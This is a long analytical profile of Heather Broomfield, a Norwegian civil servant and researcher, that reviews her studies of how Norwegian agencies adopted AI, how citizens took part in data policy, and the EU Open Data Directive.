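# Heather Broomfield: Norwegian public-sector adviser and researcher on data-driven government

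## Who is Heather Broomfield, and where has she worked?

Heather Broomfield is an Irish-born adviser in the Norwegian civil service. She was a senior adviser at the Norwegian Agency for Public Management and eGovernment (Difi) and later at its replacement, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir). In 2019 she began a doctorate at the University of Oslo on the public sector's use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Her papers, published between 2021 and 2023, are about the trouble Norwegian agencies had adopting AI, what policy leaves out about citizens and open data, and how data-driven services differ.

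### Difi and the digital agenda

Difi was set up in 2008 to reform and develop the Norwegian public sector. It had about 250 employees, split between Oslo and Leikanger, a five-hour drive from the capital. These details come from *Digital by law*, an eolas Magazine interview with Broomfield when she was in Dublin for a conference. The interview is undated, but she arrived three weeks after the Norwegian government launched its "Digital Agenda", which the magazine calls the 2016 agenda. The interview is therefore almost certainly from 2016, the earliest date available for her career.

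Much of her Dublin presentation described Norway's shared digital infrastructure. In its first phase of digital government, Norway had built seven common components that any public body could use as a basis for its own services. Four were registers of shared data, covering population, property, legal entities and electronic contact details. The other three were shared services: the portal Altinn, the eID Gateway, which gave citizens access to the services of more than 750 agencies, and Digital Mailbox, which delivered official post electronically. Public bodies had been sending over 40 million letters a year at a cost of NOK 400 million, which Broomfield equated to the cost of 668 nurses. The year before her presentation, digital communication had become the legal default, and citizens who wanted paper had to opt out.

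Broomfield said user-centric government meant more self-service and more "push services", where the state acts before anyone applies. Her example was a childcare place that the authorities offer digitally once a child is six months old. She advised other governments to start with a user need or not start at all, to work in multidisciplinary teams, and to get leaders' support first.

A good part of the interview was about open data in a loose sense. Open data normally means data published for anyone to use, and its advocates link it to government accountability and citizen participation. The Norwegian strategy, as eolas Magazine reported it, concentrated on data that public bodies could share with each other but perhaps not with outsiders. The expected gains were largely administrative: integrated services, better evaluation of policy, and savings of €5 billion over 15 years. Norway also handled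 about 200,000 freedom of information requests a year, each with a 24-hour deadline, and the hope was that open data would make most of them unnecessary. Every public body was to draw up an inventory of its data, while Difi worked on a common framework for information management to deal with duplicate databases. The magazine presents all this as the agency's work and does not identify Broomfield's share, so the interview is good evidence that she spoke for Difi on open data and information management but weak evidence that she ran either.

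The 2016 interview is a civil servant's presentation of her government's programme to a foreign audience. Apart from a remark that public trust takes time, energy and resources to build, it includes little about what could go wrong. Six years later she was criticising Norwegian policy for reducing citizens to a passive but demanding "user", though the interview itself refers to both demanding citizens and the user.

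### From Difi to Digdir

In an April 2021 profile, the University of Oslo described Broomfield as a senior adviser at Digdir, "formerly Difi", working in Leikanger. Digdir kept Difi's two locations and has a third office in Brønnøysund. In June 2026, Kragh (2026) reported for the Norwegian School of Economics, in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, that Digdir would house KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a new government unit under Hans Christian Holte that is to speed up AI adoption in the public and private sectors. Digdir, which paid for half of Broomfield's research on AI adoption, thus has the task of promoting that adoption.

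### A doctorate paid for by the employer

Norway's public sector PhD scheme (*Offentlig ph.d.*), run by the Research Council of Norway, covers part of the cost when a public body lets an employee take a doctorate relevant to its work. Broomfield started hers in 2019 at the Department of Public and International Law, as an external fellow of the law faculty's doctoral programme. The Research Council paid 50 per cent and her employer paid the rest. An undated University of Oslo staff page still lists Difi as her employer, while the April 2021 profile lists Digdir, so the arrangement continued after the agency changed.

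Her main supervisor was Malcolm Langford, a professor at the department. The University of Oslo also listed Jon Christian Fløysvik Nordrum, an associate professor at the university, and Rozemarijn van der Hilst-Ytreland of Digdir as supervisors when it announced her midway assessment, which was held on Zoom on 8 March 2022. Kirsten Sandberg, the head of department, led the assessment, and Anne Kaun, a professor at Södertörn University in Stockholm, was the assessor. Such an assessment consists of an open seminar of about 90 minutes and a closed meeting of about 30 minutes to judge whether the candidate can realistically finish in the time left and whether the project needs more supervision or important changes.

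By then the project had already changed a good deal. Its first title, as the staff page at the University of Oslo gives it, opened with "Government by Algorithm", and the rest of it was about protecting democratic values when public bodies put AI to use. Broomfield's starting point was the high trust that Norwegians place in their public sector. Private companies' experience with AI had shown that not all of its consequences were welcome, she argued, and using it ethically was more complex for the state than for a company. On a separate project page the University of Oslo set out her four original questions:

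- How far has the Norwegian public sector deployed AI?
- Which risks and challenges matter most, and do they vary with the setting?
- Which governance problems are most pressing if the sector is to keep its citizens' trust and its democratic values?
- What remedies are there, and how could the state put them into practice?

She planned first to establish a baseline of AI use and then to test whether the risks described in existing research also applied in Norway. She would then look for differences according to an organisation's digital maturity and access to data, and finally recommend remedies.

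By the midway point, the project had turned to how Norway was framing and implementing "data-driven public administration", and whether it "could and should be reframed". The University of Oslo (2022) announced a presentation of the project titled "Framing and implementing the data-driven public sector". About a year later, Broomfield's slides for a talk, *The data-driven public sector*, had the subtitle "A critical assessment of its framing and implementation". In the early version, Broomfield more or less takes for granted that AI is coming and looks for safeguards. In the later one, the goal itself is open to question, including who set it and what problem it is meant to solve.

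Her fieldwork explains part of this shift. In 2019, she and Lisa Reutter, her most frequent co-author, had surveyed Norwegian agencies about their use of AI. Their 2022 paper, *In Search of the Citizen*, describes how struck they were, on first reading the material, by the absence of citizens from it. That led them to look beyond the single organisation to the system, and to ask whom the government had invited to help form the policy.

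Broomfield also took up an idea from a 2019 article by Andrews in the journal *Public Administration*, that the challenge for public leaders in the age of the algorithm lies as much in framing problems as in solving them. She included it in the midway summary and again in her 2023 slides. Her early plan to recommend remedies seems to have receded accordingly. In *Towards a Data-Driven Public Administration* (2021), their first joint paper, Broomfield and Reutter wrote that they wanted to illuminate and explain the reform "but not to affect what happens", though they also hoped that civil servants would learn from it.

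### What "data-driven" means

Two terms appear in all of this work. *Datafication* is the process of turning more of people's lives, and more of what government does, into data that someone can analyse and act on. *Data-driven public administration* is the kind of government that is supposed to result. Broomfield and Reutter define it as two interwoven processes: the state uses more data and different data, and it analyses them with more advanced methods, such as machine learning, to feed the results back into its existing work. For an audience in Copenhagen, Broomfield (2023), in *The Potential of the Data Driven Public Sector*, shortened this to "more, different and new data" combined with advanced methods for analysing and recirculating them. Reutter, in *Åpenhet og borgerperspektiv i datadrevet forvaltning* ("Openness and the citizen's perspective in data-driven administration"), gives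 the same combination and adds that its purpose is to classify, control and predict.

This feedback separates data-driven administration from ordinary digitalisation. A tax return filed online is digital. It becomes part of data-driven administration when, for example, the tax office runs a model over millions of returns and other records to find patterns that suggest fraud, and uses the output to choose which returns a caseworker opens. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, whereas data-driven systems look for patterns in the data and use them to support or make decisions.

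The OECD describes a data-driven public sector as one that recognises data as "a strategic asset" and uses it to anticipate users' needs and deliver better services. Broomfield and Reutter quote this definition, but their own leaves out the benefits, so they can ask whether using data produces them.

The distinction also changes how the components she had presented in Dublin can be understood. The registers hold what Norwegians call register data, structured records on people, companies and property that the state keeps under legal mandates. The online services produce behavioural data, which are records of how people use them. In 2016 both were mainly meant to make services run smoothly, but in the later papers they supply the data for prediction.

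### Her co-authors

Lisa Reutter was a doctoral candidate in sociology and political science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) when she and Broomfield wrote their first paper together. Reutter has since written a thesis there, *Datafication of Public Administration: Between Policy and Practice*, which Norwegian SciTech News has covered. Christopher Wilson was first author, with Broomfield, of *Learning how to do AI* (2023), a study of how public managers learn about AI from one another. Mona Naomi Lintvedt and Broomfield wrote a 2022 article in the Norwegian journal of welfare research, *Tidsskrift for velferdsforskning*, on whether Norway is stumbling into an algorithmic welfare dystopia.

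### Studying one's own sector

The obvious advantage of Broomfield's position is access. Reutter (2022) points out in *Constraining context* that corporate datafication practices are often hidden and that critical researchers struggle to gain access to them. In the 2021 paper, Broomfield and Reutter made it a principle to work with "those at the coalface" rather than from afar. They also quote Barth and Arnold's 1999 warning about AI researchers who are cut off from the people who run public administration. They found their participants through the public sector AI forum, a network that practitioners had set up and closed to private companies, and the forum helped distribute the survey. It is hard to tell how much of this they owed to Broomfield's post, because Reutter, whose listed affiliations were all academic, worked on the same material.

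The risk to independence is easier to document. Digdir employed Broomfield, paid half the cost of the doctorate and supplied one of the three supervisors. One of the two policy documents analysed in the 2021 paper is a 2018 study of data sharing by Difi, so she was assessing her own employer's work. The paper gives her Digdir post on its first page, but its funding statement lists NTNU and the Research Council's scheme and omits the agency's half. It also declares no conflict of interest. A fuller statement would have been easy to include. The study design also matters here, because Broomfield and her co-author interviewed no policymakers or agency leaders, so policy enters the paper only through documents. They also promised participants anonymity, which probably made them more frank but prevents readers from checking which agencies they came from.

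Still, the arrangement does not seem to have softened her conclusions, which are critical of policy. The 2021 paper calls the official emphasis on data access, infrastructure and data quality oversimplified and deterministic. Broomfield's slides, on Digdir's own template, include a line from her article with Lintvedt saying, in effect, that Norway's use of AI is deliberate policy but that nobody is steering it. The agency evidently tolerated public criticism. It is harder to judge from outside whether its money and supervision shaped which questions she asked, and the published papers do not address this.

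### The thesis and her present post

Broomfield was due to submit her thesis at the end of November 2023. Her latest dated affiliation is from the same year, when she signed the slides, which use Digdir's template, as "UiO" (University of Oslo). Searches have found no thesis, defence or later post. She is not in the University of Oslo's *Disputations*, an undated list of the department's defences. She is also not in the name index of the 2025 catalogue of digitalisation projects at OsloMet, Oslo's other large university, but that index lists only project leaders.

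## What did her studies find when Norwegian agencies began to use AI?

When Broomfield started her doctorate, she wanted to know how far Norwegian public bodies had got with AI. She and Lisa Reutter surveyed 26 organisations in 2019 and found that only four had a system in production. Most of the others were still planning or running pilots. Broomfield and Reutter recruited the organisations through the public sector AI forum, whose members were all either using AI systems or planning to, so the share with a system in production was almost certainly lower across the whole public sector.

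### The survey and the interviews

Broomfield and Reutter invited all 46 organisations that were then members of the forum and got answers from 35 practitioners in 26 of them, a response rate of 56 per cent. The respondents were system planners and designers, not caseworkers who meet the public. Almost three-quarters of the organisations had fewer than 500 employees. Because "data-driven" was still a vague term, the researchers asked about AI and data science, which the respondents knew.

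In the main question, respondents rated 13 possible challenges from 1 (no challenge at all) to 5 (a very big challenge). The list was inspired by earlier research, such as Redden's 2018 study of the Canadian government. About three months later, the researchers interviewed staff from 12 of the organisations for 60 to 90 minutes. They showed the interviewees a graph of their own ratings next to the forum's average and asked them to explain each rating. This was a sensible way to use such a small survey, because the ratings are more useful for starting a discussion than as measurements. The researchers themselves say the sample is suitable only for descriptive statistics.

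For the policy side, they read the Difi study of data sharing and the government's 2019 digitalisation strategy for the public sector. They treated an issue as a high priority if policymakers mentioned it often, emphasised it or asked for concrete action on it.

### What was holding the agencies back

The most common applications were fraud control and decision support for caseworkers. Many practitioners also hoped to predict what citizens and organisations would need. Funding was a problem, partly because public bodies tend to fund projects with an end date, but a data-driven system changes how people work and needs resources for as long as it runs. Agencies often started a small pilot, evaluated it and then stopped when it was time to scale it up.

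Organisational culture came out as the biggest challenge in the survey, closely followed by privacy and security, and then by legal and regulatory frameworks. Next came data quality, access to data, uncertainty about where to use AI, and competence. Project funding, technical infrastructure and ethics were further down. Pressure from leadership, insecurity among citizens and fear of job cuts were at the bottom. (The chart in the paper has this order upside down, with culture on the last line, but the text makes clear that culture was the main concern.)

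By "culture" many respondents meant resistance to change, which they often put down to their colleagues' age. An interviewee at a small public body said there wasn't enough time to wait for "natural retirement" to solve the problem. Broomfield and Reutter are rightly wary of this explanation. Redden had warned, after hearing similar talk in Canada, that calling reluctance a "culture clash" may silence legitimate concerns. Blaming reluctant bureaucrats for slow progress is also easier than admitting that the work is complicated. Moreover, most respondents were trying to introduce AI themselves, and the colleagues they found resistant had no chance to reply. Culture's top ranking is therefore good evidence of how AI teams saw their organisations, but much weaker evidence of what those organisations were like.

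Practitioners found it hard to get legal permission to use register data for anything other than its original purpose, and several organisations were seeking broader legal mandates. One interviewee said that public-sector lawyers were openly discussing whether the whole sector could count as one entity under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, so that agencies could share personal data freely. Many practitioners asked for "regulatory sandboxes", protected settings for experimenting with advanced technology.

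Much also depended on an agency's own lawyers. Less experienced organisations tended to divide them into progressive lawyers, who interpreted the law broadly, and conservative ones, who got in the way. More experienced organisations seemed to work well with theirs. Both groups of organisations thought lawyers in general understood too little about what the technology does.

### Did policymakers see the same problems?

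Broomfield and Reutter call infrastructure, access to data and data quality the "policy darlings". The government wanted cloud solutions and national catalogues of data and of APIs, the interfaces through which one system fetches data from another. It expected releasing the data to bring about the transformation more or less by itself. Practitioners often sighed "enough data already". They had found that technically correct data could still cause trouble, for example because an agency had collected them for another purpose or they were biased. The government and practitioners both worried about law and privacy, but culture, organisation and competence were mainly practitioners' concerns. This may be partly because it is easier to count the datasets an agency has shared than changes in how people work.

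I would not be faithful to the ratings if this contrast stood without qualification.

In the survey, data quality came fourth and access to data fifth, ahead of competence in seventh place, even though the paper counts competence among "practitioner obsessions". Only culture, in first place, and technical infrastructure, in ninth, fit the paper's contrast between practitioners and policymakers well. Competence has more weight in the interviews, where everyone stressed in-house expertise, but the survey ratings alone show that practitioners and policymakers largely agreed that data were a problem. In 2024 Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, still found that central government lacked adequate infrastructure and access to good data, so policymakers had good reason to emphasise these problems.

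Norway also promotes data sharing centrally and leaves the use of data to each organisation. Officials may therefore have known about the cultural problems but considered them the agencies' responsibility, which the two policy documents alone might not show. The government did deliver much of what it had emphasised. Stortinget's progress list, *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024), includes a resource centre for data sharing, which became part of Digdir in 2021, and an API catalogue that Digdir manages.

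### Competence, consultants and leaders

Every organisation in the 2019 study wanted technical, legal and subject experts to work together from the start, but many found this difficult. Few saw a need for social scientists or specialists in public administration. Many practitioners thought the subject experts should identify uses for AI, but those experts often knew too little about the technology to do so. Several participants told Broomfield and Reutter that "no one really sees a need for this".

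Only a minority of the 26 Norwegian organisations relied mainly on consultants, though earlier researchers had feared that governments without their own experts would let private companies shape public services. The paper's text puts the share at 30 per cent, but its chart shows 23 per cent, with 46 per cent relying mainly on their own staff, 23 per cent on an even mix and 8 per cent on some other arrangement. The chart is probably right, because its percentages match 6, 12, 6 and 2 of the 26 organisations.

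Experienced practitioners favoured keeping the work in-house because they thought that consultants understood too little about public-sector data and responsibilities, that models needed regular maintenance, and that an agency had to understand and control what it was doing. Some of the larger agencies said they were inundated with applicants, while smaller ones struggled to recruit. More recently, however, Statistics Norway's *Digitalisation and ICT in the public sector* found that 76 per cent of the central government bodies that had tried to recruit ICT specialists in 2025 had problems doing so, though that category is much broader than data science.

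Practitioners said that some of their leaders saw no value in AI, some expected far too much of it, and others treated it as one more digital tool. The last attitude was common in organisations that had considered themselves data-driven for years. No leaders took part, so these accounts are second-hand.

### The "unseen" issues

Broomfield and Reutter end with the "unseen", their term for risks that researchers had described but policymakers and practitioners rarely discussed. One is a shift in power between state and citizen. As agencies share more data, the state sees more of its citizens and becomes better able to predict and influence what they do. Practitioners cared about public trust but often equated it with privacy, and saw little to worry about as long as they followed the law. When one interviewee said that society needed to agree on what it wanted, a colleague replied, "Yes, but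 this is above our heads".

The same reasoning helps explain the low rating for ethics. Agencies with sensitive data, such as health data, regarded ethics as a major challenge, while those with technical data did not. Many had only just started with AI and had not yet faced an ethical dilemma. The researchers point out that anonymised data fall outside data protection law, but organisations can still use them to influence or discriminate against people.

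They worried about the combined effect of projects for control, such as detecting fraud, which made up most of those under way. Each could be harmless and easy for its own agency to justify, but together they might move the country towards more state control instead of better services. Nobody could check, because there was no central coordination and no way of knowing which projects were in production or on the way. Only four organisations had projects in production, so this was a worry about the future, and the study has no data on combined effects. It is still a good argument for keeping a national overview, whether or not the worry turns out to be justified.

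Reliance on private cloud providers also went largely undiscussed in 2019, when agencies were building their own expertise while running more of their work on Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services. The issue has since received more attention. In *KI i offentlig sektor 2026*, Sommerfeldt (2026) wrote that digital sovereignty and Europe's need to find its own way were the hottest topic on the main stage of that year's GoForIT conference on AI in the public sector. Sommerfeldt added that this was in line with a progress report that "Heather Broomfield from KI Norge" had given at another conference. So by the autumn of 2026, Broomfield was speaking for KI Norge, the government's new AI unit.

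### Learning in the AI forum

Everyone interviewed in 2019 considered the AI forum important, and they described it as a safe place to learn from success and failure. Wilson and Broomfield later used administrative data and interviews to study what kinds of knowledge public managers could get from such a forum, which differences between organisations affected their learning, and what the managers did to overcome those differences.

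They used boundary theory, which is about how knowledge passes between groups with different tasks, rules and vocabularies. A tax official and a hospital manager may both work with machine learning, for example, but they answer to different laws and may mean different things by "risk". Knowledge that is obvious to one needs translating before the other can use it.

Wilson and Broomfield concluded that unstructured forums are better at passing on tacit procedural knowledge than declarative knowledge about AI. Tacit procedural knowledge is know-how that people have never written down, such as how to get a project past a cautious legal department. Declarative knowledge is facts that someone can state, such as what a certain type of model can do. The difference is probably because people share know-how when they talk about their own projects at informal meetings, whereas facts about AI need a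 teacher and some kind of order. They also emphasise social trust and the structure of the network. Trust presumably matters most when people talk about their failures, and it probably helped that no vendors were in the room.

The study covers one forum in a country with unusually high trust, so its findings may not apply everywhere. They do suggest a limit to what the forum could do about the gaps that practitioners had described in 2019. Lawyers who do not understand machine learning lack factual knowledge, which informal exchange passes on less well than other kinds. The forum also had only 46 member organisations, while Norway's municipalities alone number 358. Knutsen, Hannay and Riegler (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* that policy, strategy and implementation must all include feedback loops so that the entire public sector can learn from AI projects.

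### AI use since 2019

The 2019 figures are now out of date. In the autumn of 2023, 34 per cent of central government bodies said they used AI in their daily work, and about a year and a half later 70 per cent did, according to the employer survey reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år* ("AI use in the state doubles in a year and a half"). In November 2026, Wien (2026) reported in *Tre av fire har tatt i bruk kunstig intelligens* that three in four municipalities had adopted AI, though most made only limited use of it.

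Much of this growth is in a different kind of AI. In 2019 the agencies were mostly trying to build models for their own casework. Krogstie (2025), in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens (KI) i norsk offentlig sektor*, analysed answers from 273 public bodies and found that the most widespread type was commercial models, such as ChatGPT, without any training on the organisation's own data. About 74 per cent used these, while 49 per cent had AI built into their systems or tools. When the survey asked how far their work with AI had come, most were still at an early stage:

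| Stage of AI work in 2025 | State and regional bodies | Municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and planning | 50% | 76% |
| Developing or buying | 20% | 21% |
| Implementing | 26% | 2% |
| In operation | 3% | 0.6% |

The share of public bodies that "use AI" depends heavily on the definition. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, wanted 80 per cent of public bodies to use it in 2025. Krogstie calculated that close to 100 per cent of state bodies and close to 80 per cent of municipalities used AI if even slight use counted, but would count only those that used it at least "to some extent". No organisation said it used AI to a very large extent.

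Agencies seem to have been slower to adopt AI for casework with personal data, the kind of use that most concerned Broomfield and Reutter. *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector in Norway* (2024), based on a survey of 200 organisations and 19 interviews, found that few projects involving personal data were in production, despite significant political pressure to use AI.

The obstacles have changed too. In Krogstie's 2025 figures, 56 per cent of organisations saw high investment costs as a barrier to a large or very large extent, and 51 per cent said the same of legal challenges. The share that said this of data problems fell from 45 to 29 per cent in a year, and of unwillingness to change or resistance among staff from 18 to 9 per cent. Legal challenges have stayed near the top since 2019, while culture, the biggest challenge then, is now close to the bottom. The comparison with 2019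 is rough, because the categories differ and most of the 2025 respondents were heads of IT. It may also be easier to persuade staff to try a chatbot than to accept a model that changes how they handle cases. Sommerfeldt still considers change management a key to success, along with digital maturity and AI competence, but works for Bouvet, a consultancy, and consultancies sell help with such things.

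Few feared job cuts in 2019, and only 6 per cent of organisations in Krogstie's data reported any reduction in staffing from AI. About a quarter of state bodies reported lower costs, and 65 per cent said they completed tasks faster.

### Is there now an overview of AI projects?

A public overview now partly fills the gap that Broomfield and Reutter described. Digdir and NORA.ai, a Norwegian AI research consortium, compiled a list that had 178 public-sector projects at various stages of development in March 2023. The OECD called it "non-exhaustive". The list is part of the national data catalogue, and its entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Artificial intelligence* listing, last modified in March 2026, marks it as active. Digdir also runs a web portal, described in KI Norge's *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector*, with guidance, a sandbox and documented examples of AI use, but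 the examples are not a register.

A citizen or researcher can use an incomplete list to confirm that a project exists, but not that an agency has no others. The number of projects is also a poor measure of their combined effect on the people whose data they use. The OECD credits Norway with progress on AI governance but says more work is needed on algorithmic transparency, audits and impact assessments.

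## What does she say Norwegian and European data policy leaves out?

Even a complete public list of AI projects would only show Norwegians what their agencies had already decided to build. In three publications from 2022 and 2023, Broomfield and her co-authors examine the policies in which governments decide what they want public data and AI for. She argues that Norwegian policymakers rarely involve citizens in these decisions, that nobody steers the resulting use of AI, and that the EU's open data law no longer reflects the democratic reasons for opening data.

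### A scale of citizen participation

*In Search of the Citizen*, which Broomfield wrote with Lisa Reutter, uses a scale from Cardullo and Kitchin's *Being a 'citizen' in the smart city* (2018). A smart city manages traffic, lighting and other services with networked sensors and software. Companies and city authorities had begun to call such projects "citizen-focused", and Cardullo and Kitchin devised the scale to check that claim for projects in Dublin.

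Cardullo and Kitchin started from a ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, which ranks forms of participation in urban planning by how much power citizens have over the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, the authorities steer or educate people. On the next three, which Arnstein called tokenism, people receive information, give opinions or make suggestions, but can rarely change what others have already decided. On the top three, citizens share the decision or make it themselves. Cardullo and Kitchin's "scaffold" adds a level for consumers, who choose between the services on offer, and describes the citizen's typical role at each level.

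| Form of participation | Levels | Citizen's role | Examples from Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Leader, decision-maker, co-creator | Code for Ireland, hackathons |
| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, information | Proposer, tester, recipient | Fix-Your-Street, Dublin Dashboard |
| Consumerism | Choice | Consumer, resident | Smart meters, smart buildings |
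| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Learner, user, data-point | Dublin Bikes, traffic control |

Dublin's traffic control is an example of non-participation on the scaffold. About 800 sensors in the roads register passing vehicles, and a computer uses the readings to time the traffic lights. Drivers supply the data and obey the lights but have no say in the system. This would be non-participation even if traffic flowed perfectly, because the scaffold measures people's power over a service, not the service's quality.

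### Where did Norwegian citizens end up?

Cardullo and Kitchin used the scaffold to grade individual projects, while Broomfield and Reutter applied it to a whole system of government. They asked whom the government included when it wrote its strategies, and how policy documents and public employees described citizens. They drew on their 2019 survey and interviews and an extensive analysis of policy documents.

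Broomfield and Reutter placed Norway near the bottom of the scale. Non-participation was most apparent in policymaking, while the authorities worked actively with the private sector in every phase, from writing policy to carrying it out. The researchers had not expected this, because Norway has a tradition of "corporate pluralism", a term they take from the political scientist Stein Rokkan, in which the state makes policy together with interest organisations and business associations. They found that data policymaking still included business but rarely included civil society.

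Citizens appeared in the material mainly as people with demands. In a conference version of the study, *Datafication in the Public Sector* (Storstein Spilker, Reuter and colleagues, 2020), officials argued that citizens expected better and better services, so agencies had to make more use of data to keep the public's trust. The officials justified the reform by what citizens wanted but did not involve them in it. Most practitioners agreed that data should serve the good of society, but only one interviewee recognised that changing how the state classifies and controls people also raises broader political questions.

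Policy slogans also promised citizens something without giving them a part in deciding what they need. In a presentation of the article, Reutter lists "the user at the centre", "based on needs" and "for the good of society". Broomfield and Reutter call this approach paternalistic because the authorities decide what is best for people, top-down because the initiative comes from above, and technocratic because the authorities treat a political reform as a technical matter.

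These terms come largely from the scaffold, which creates a problem that Cardullo and Kitchin do not discuss. "User" is one of the roles in the lowest category, so a Norwegian strategy that uses the word already sounds like non-participation. But the word can mean more than that in Norway, where hospital trusts, for example, have "user committees" that include patients' representatives. The vocabulary is therefore weaker evidence than the finding about who took part.

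The survey is even weaker evidence. Broomfield and Reutter designed it to map obstacles to AI, and only one of its 13 possible challenges, insecurity among citizens, mentioned citizens. It is not very surprising that the system designers who answered it said little about participation. The documents are a better test, since one would expect a national strategy to explain the public's role.

Another limitation is that the scaffold was applied to the whole system, so it gives little detail about individual services. A colleague on the same conference panel, Tangni Cunningham Dahl-Jørgensen, pointed out that the Nordic countries have a long tradition of involving users in service design. Anne Aasback, also on the panel, studied the digital activity plan at NAV, the labour and welfare administration. Clients could use it to set goals, see what NAV had registered about them and comment if they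 disagreed. But the plan also worked as a contract, and clients who broke it could lose money. Clients had some influence over their own plan, but it gave them no say in whether NAV should use such a tool.

### Do elections, consultations and trust already represent citizens?

Elections give Norwegians influence over data policy only if the parties disagree about it in public. An obvious objection to Broomfield and Reutter, that voters can replace the governments that write the digitalisation strategies, depends on that disagreement. Broomfield's 2023 slides include some evidence that it had been missing. That year the Socialist Left Party accused the authorities of having "slept through class" on digitalisation, and Nikolai Astrup, a former digitalisation minister from the Conservatives, said much the same of politicians as a group. These quotations show that politicians had paid too little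 attention, not that they had kept citizens out, but the result for a voter is similar.

Voters do not seem to have pressed the matter either. NAV's *Demokratiske algoritmer* summarises a survey in which the research institute NORCE asked a representative sample of Norwegians about machine learning in public administration, partly through scenarios that could become realistic at NAV. The subject was not a high priority for them. Perhaps they were content to leave it to officials, or had heard too little about it to have a view. The survey is also an example of a public body asking citizens what they think, though on the scaffold it would only count as consultation.

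Formal consultation exists too. Kjernsmo (2023), a private individual, sent the government proposals for its new digitalisation strategy, including a technology centre with a democratic mandate and clear answers about the power of technology companies. Broomfield and Reutter conclude that citizens cannot challenge the thinking behind datafication through "institutionalized or more informal channels", which goes too far if they mean that no channels exist. They would presumably answer that commenting on a government's plan gives nobody power over it, which is why Arnstein put consultation under tokenism. That is reasonable, but most Norwegian policy would fail this standard, and most Norwegians probably don't consider their other policies undemocratic.

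High trust is a weaker defence, because people who trust the tax authorities to behave decently have not agreed to every new use of their tax records. Trust may even explain why so few people ask for a say. The officials also reasoned, oddly, that agencies could lose trust by using too little data.

Whether the state should put its money into detecting fraud or into helping people claim what they are owed is a political choice that expertise in statistics can't settle. In Norwegian SciTech News' *What happens when artificial intelligence is used in public administration?*, Reutter similarly says that Norwegians tend to see technological development as apolitical and "natural", although it shifts power between citizen and state. There is still a case for leaving such policy to experts. Few people could judge the design of a fraud-detection model, and Cardullo and Kitchin report that critics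 of Arnstein's ladder have argued that specialists can act for citizens on matters of which citizens have little experience, and that a service under citizens' control is not necessarily more inclusive.

Broomfield and Reutter make a good case that citizens had almost no direct part in Norway's data policy. They do not show that the policy lacked democratic authority. Whether it did depends on how much direct participation a representative democracy needs.

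### Is Norway stumbling into a welfare dystopia?

In 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, warned that humankind had to change course to avoid stumbling "zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia". Broomfield and Mona Naomi Lintvedt adapted his phrase for the title of their article, changing "digital" to "algorithmic" and turning the warning into a question about Norway.

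*Hindrance or helper?* (Ikdahl, 2024) puts Alston's warning beside a much more hopeful view from Tore Tennøe, the director of the Norwegian Board of Technology. Tennøe said in 2017 that the golden age of the Norwegian economy would soon be over and that digital technology offered ways to maintain good welfare services. The two views are compatible, because a government can need the technology and still introduce it carelessly.

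The word "stumbling" suggests carelessness, which fits the article's central claim that the use of AI in Norway is "en villet politikk, men den er ikke styrt" (the policy is intended, but nobody steers it). The first half is easy to support, because successive governments have urged public bodies to use more data and AI. The second half makes more sense as a claim about direction than about a lack of rules, since data protection and administrative law already limited what public bodies could do. The law may determine whether NAV can use certain records for a certain purpose, but it does not establish which kinds of prediction are desirable in a welfare state, or how many.

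One of the policy slogans in Broomfield's slides is "digitalisation-friendly regulation". It describes law as something that should make digitalisation easier. A government that sees law mainly this way will look for and remove rules that hinder AI, and may give less thought to where it needs new limits.

Sigbjørn Gjelsvik, then the minister for municipalities, said that Norway had an AI policy in place. Embla Helle Nerland, a doctoral student in the sociology of law, replied in the newspaper Aftenposten that the policy lacked clarity. According to Lund University's *Norway needs a clearer AI policy*, she wanted one that respected democracy and human rights. The OECD has since recommended a more "whole-of-government approach" to delivering AI in Norway, which lends some support to Broomfield and Lintvedt's argument.

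Norway may, though, leave such decisions to individual agencies and municipalities on purpose. A hospital and a tax office have different tasks, and managing their AI projects centrally might make them worse. This is a fair reason to let each body choose its own tools, but it doesn't address Broomfield and Reutter's earlier worry about the combined effect of many agencies' control projects.

The "dystopia" is harder to find in Norway. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) uses examples from the Netherlands to examine what AI means for welfare surveillance, but few Norwegian AI projects involving personal data had gone into production by 2024. By 2020, NAV had automated tools intended to identify clients who needed closer guidance. For *Menneske og maskin* (2026), a report by the Norwegian research institute Fafo, NAV counsellors in focus groups tried out a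 prototype of AI decision support that researchers had built. They thought it could save time and make them less likely to overlook important information, as long as they could understand, check and overrule it. The report, published four years after Broomfield and Lintvedt's article, concluded that the legal, organisational and professional frameworks needed were not necessarily in place.

### Open data without its purpose

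Broomfield's third criticism concerns a 2019 EU directive whose full title covers both "open data" and "the re-use of public sector information". In *Where is open data in the Open Data Directive?*, Broomfield (2023) argues that these come from two traditions. One is the open data movement, which seeks accountability and participation. The other is re-use, an economic idea in which companies turn non-sensitive public data into products for the European market. The directive developed from a 2003 directive on re-use, to which the EU later added the language of open data.

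Broomfield finds that the directive "somewhat" respects the movement's original principles, which were largely technical, but separates them from the reasons behind them. The rules on "high-value datasets" illustrate this. The Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data, said the rules require public bodies to provide these datasets free of charge, in machine-readable form, through APIs and, where relevant, as a bulk download. These requirements largely meet the movement's technical demands, but the foundation also complained that the public had no established way of influencing which datasets the authorities would choose.

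The choice matters because different data serve different purposes. The directive's categories are geospatial data, earth observation and environment, meteorology, statistics, companies and their ownership, and mobility. A company can use mobility data to build a travel app, but a resident who wants to know why the council closed a bus route needs the council's cost estimates and meeting minutes. Some of the categories do serve accountability, especially company ownership, which journalists can use to find out who is behind a firm that wins public contracts. The directive therefore has more democratic value than the economic language suggests, though that value is partly a by-product.

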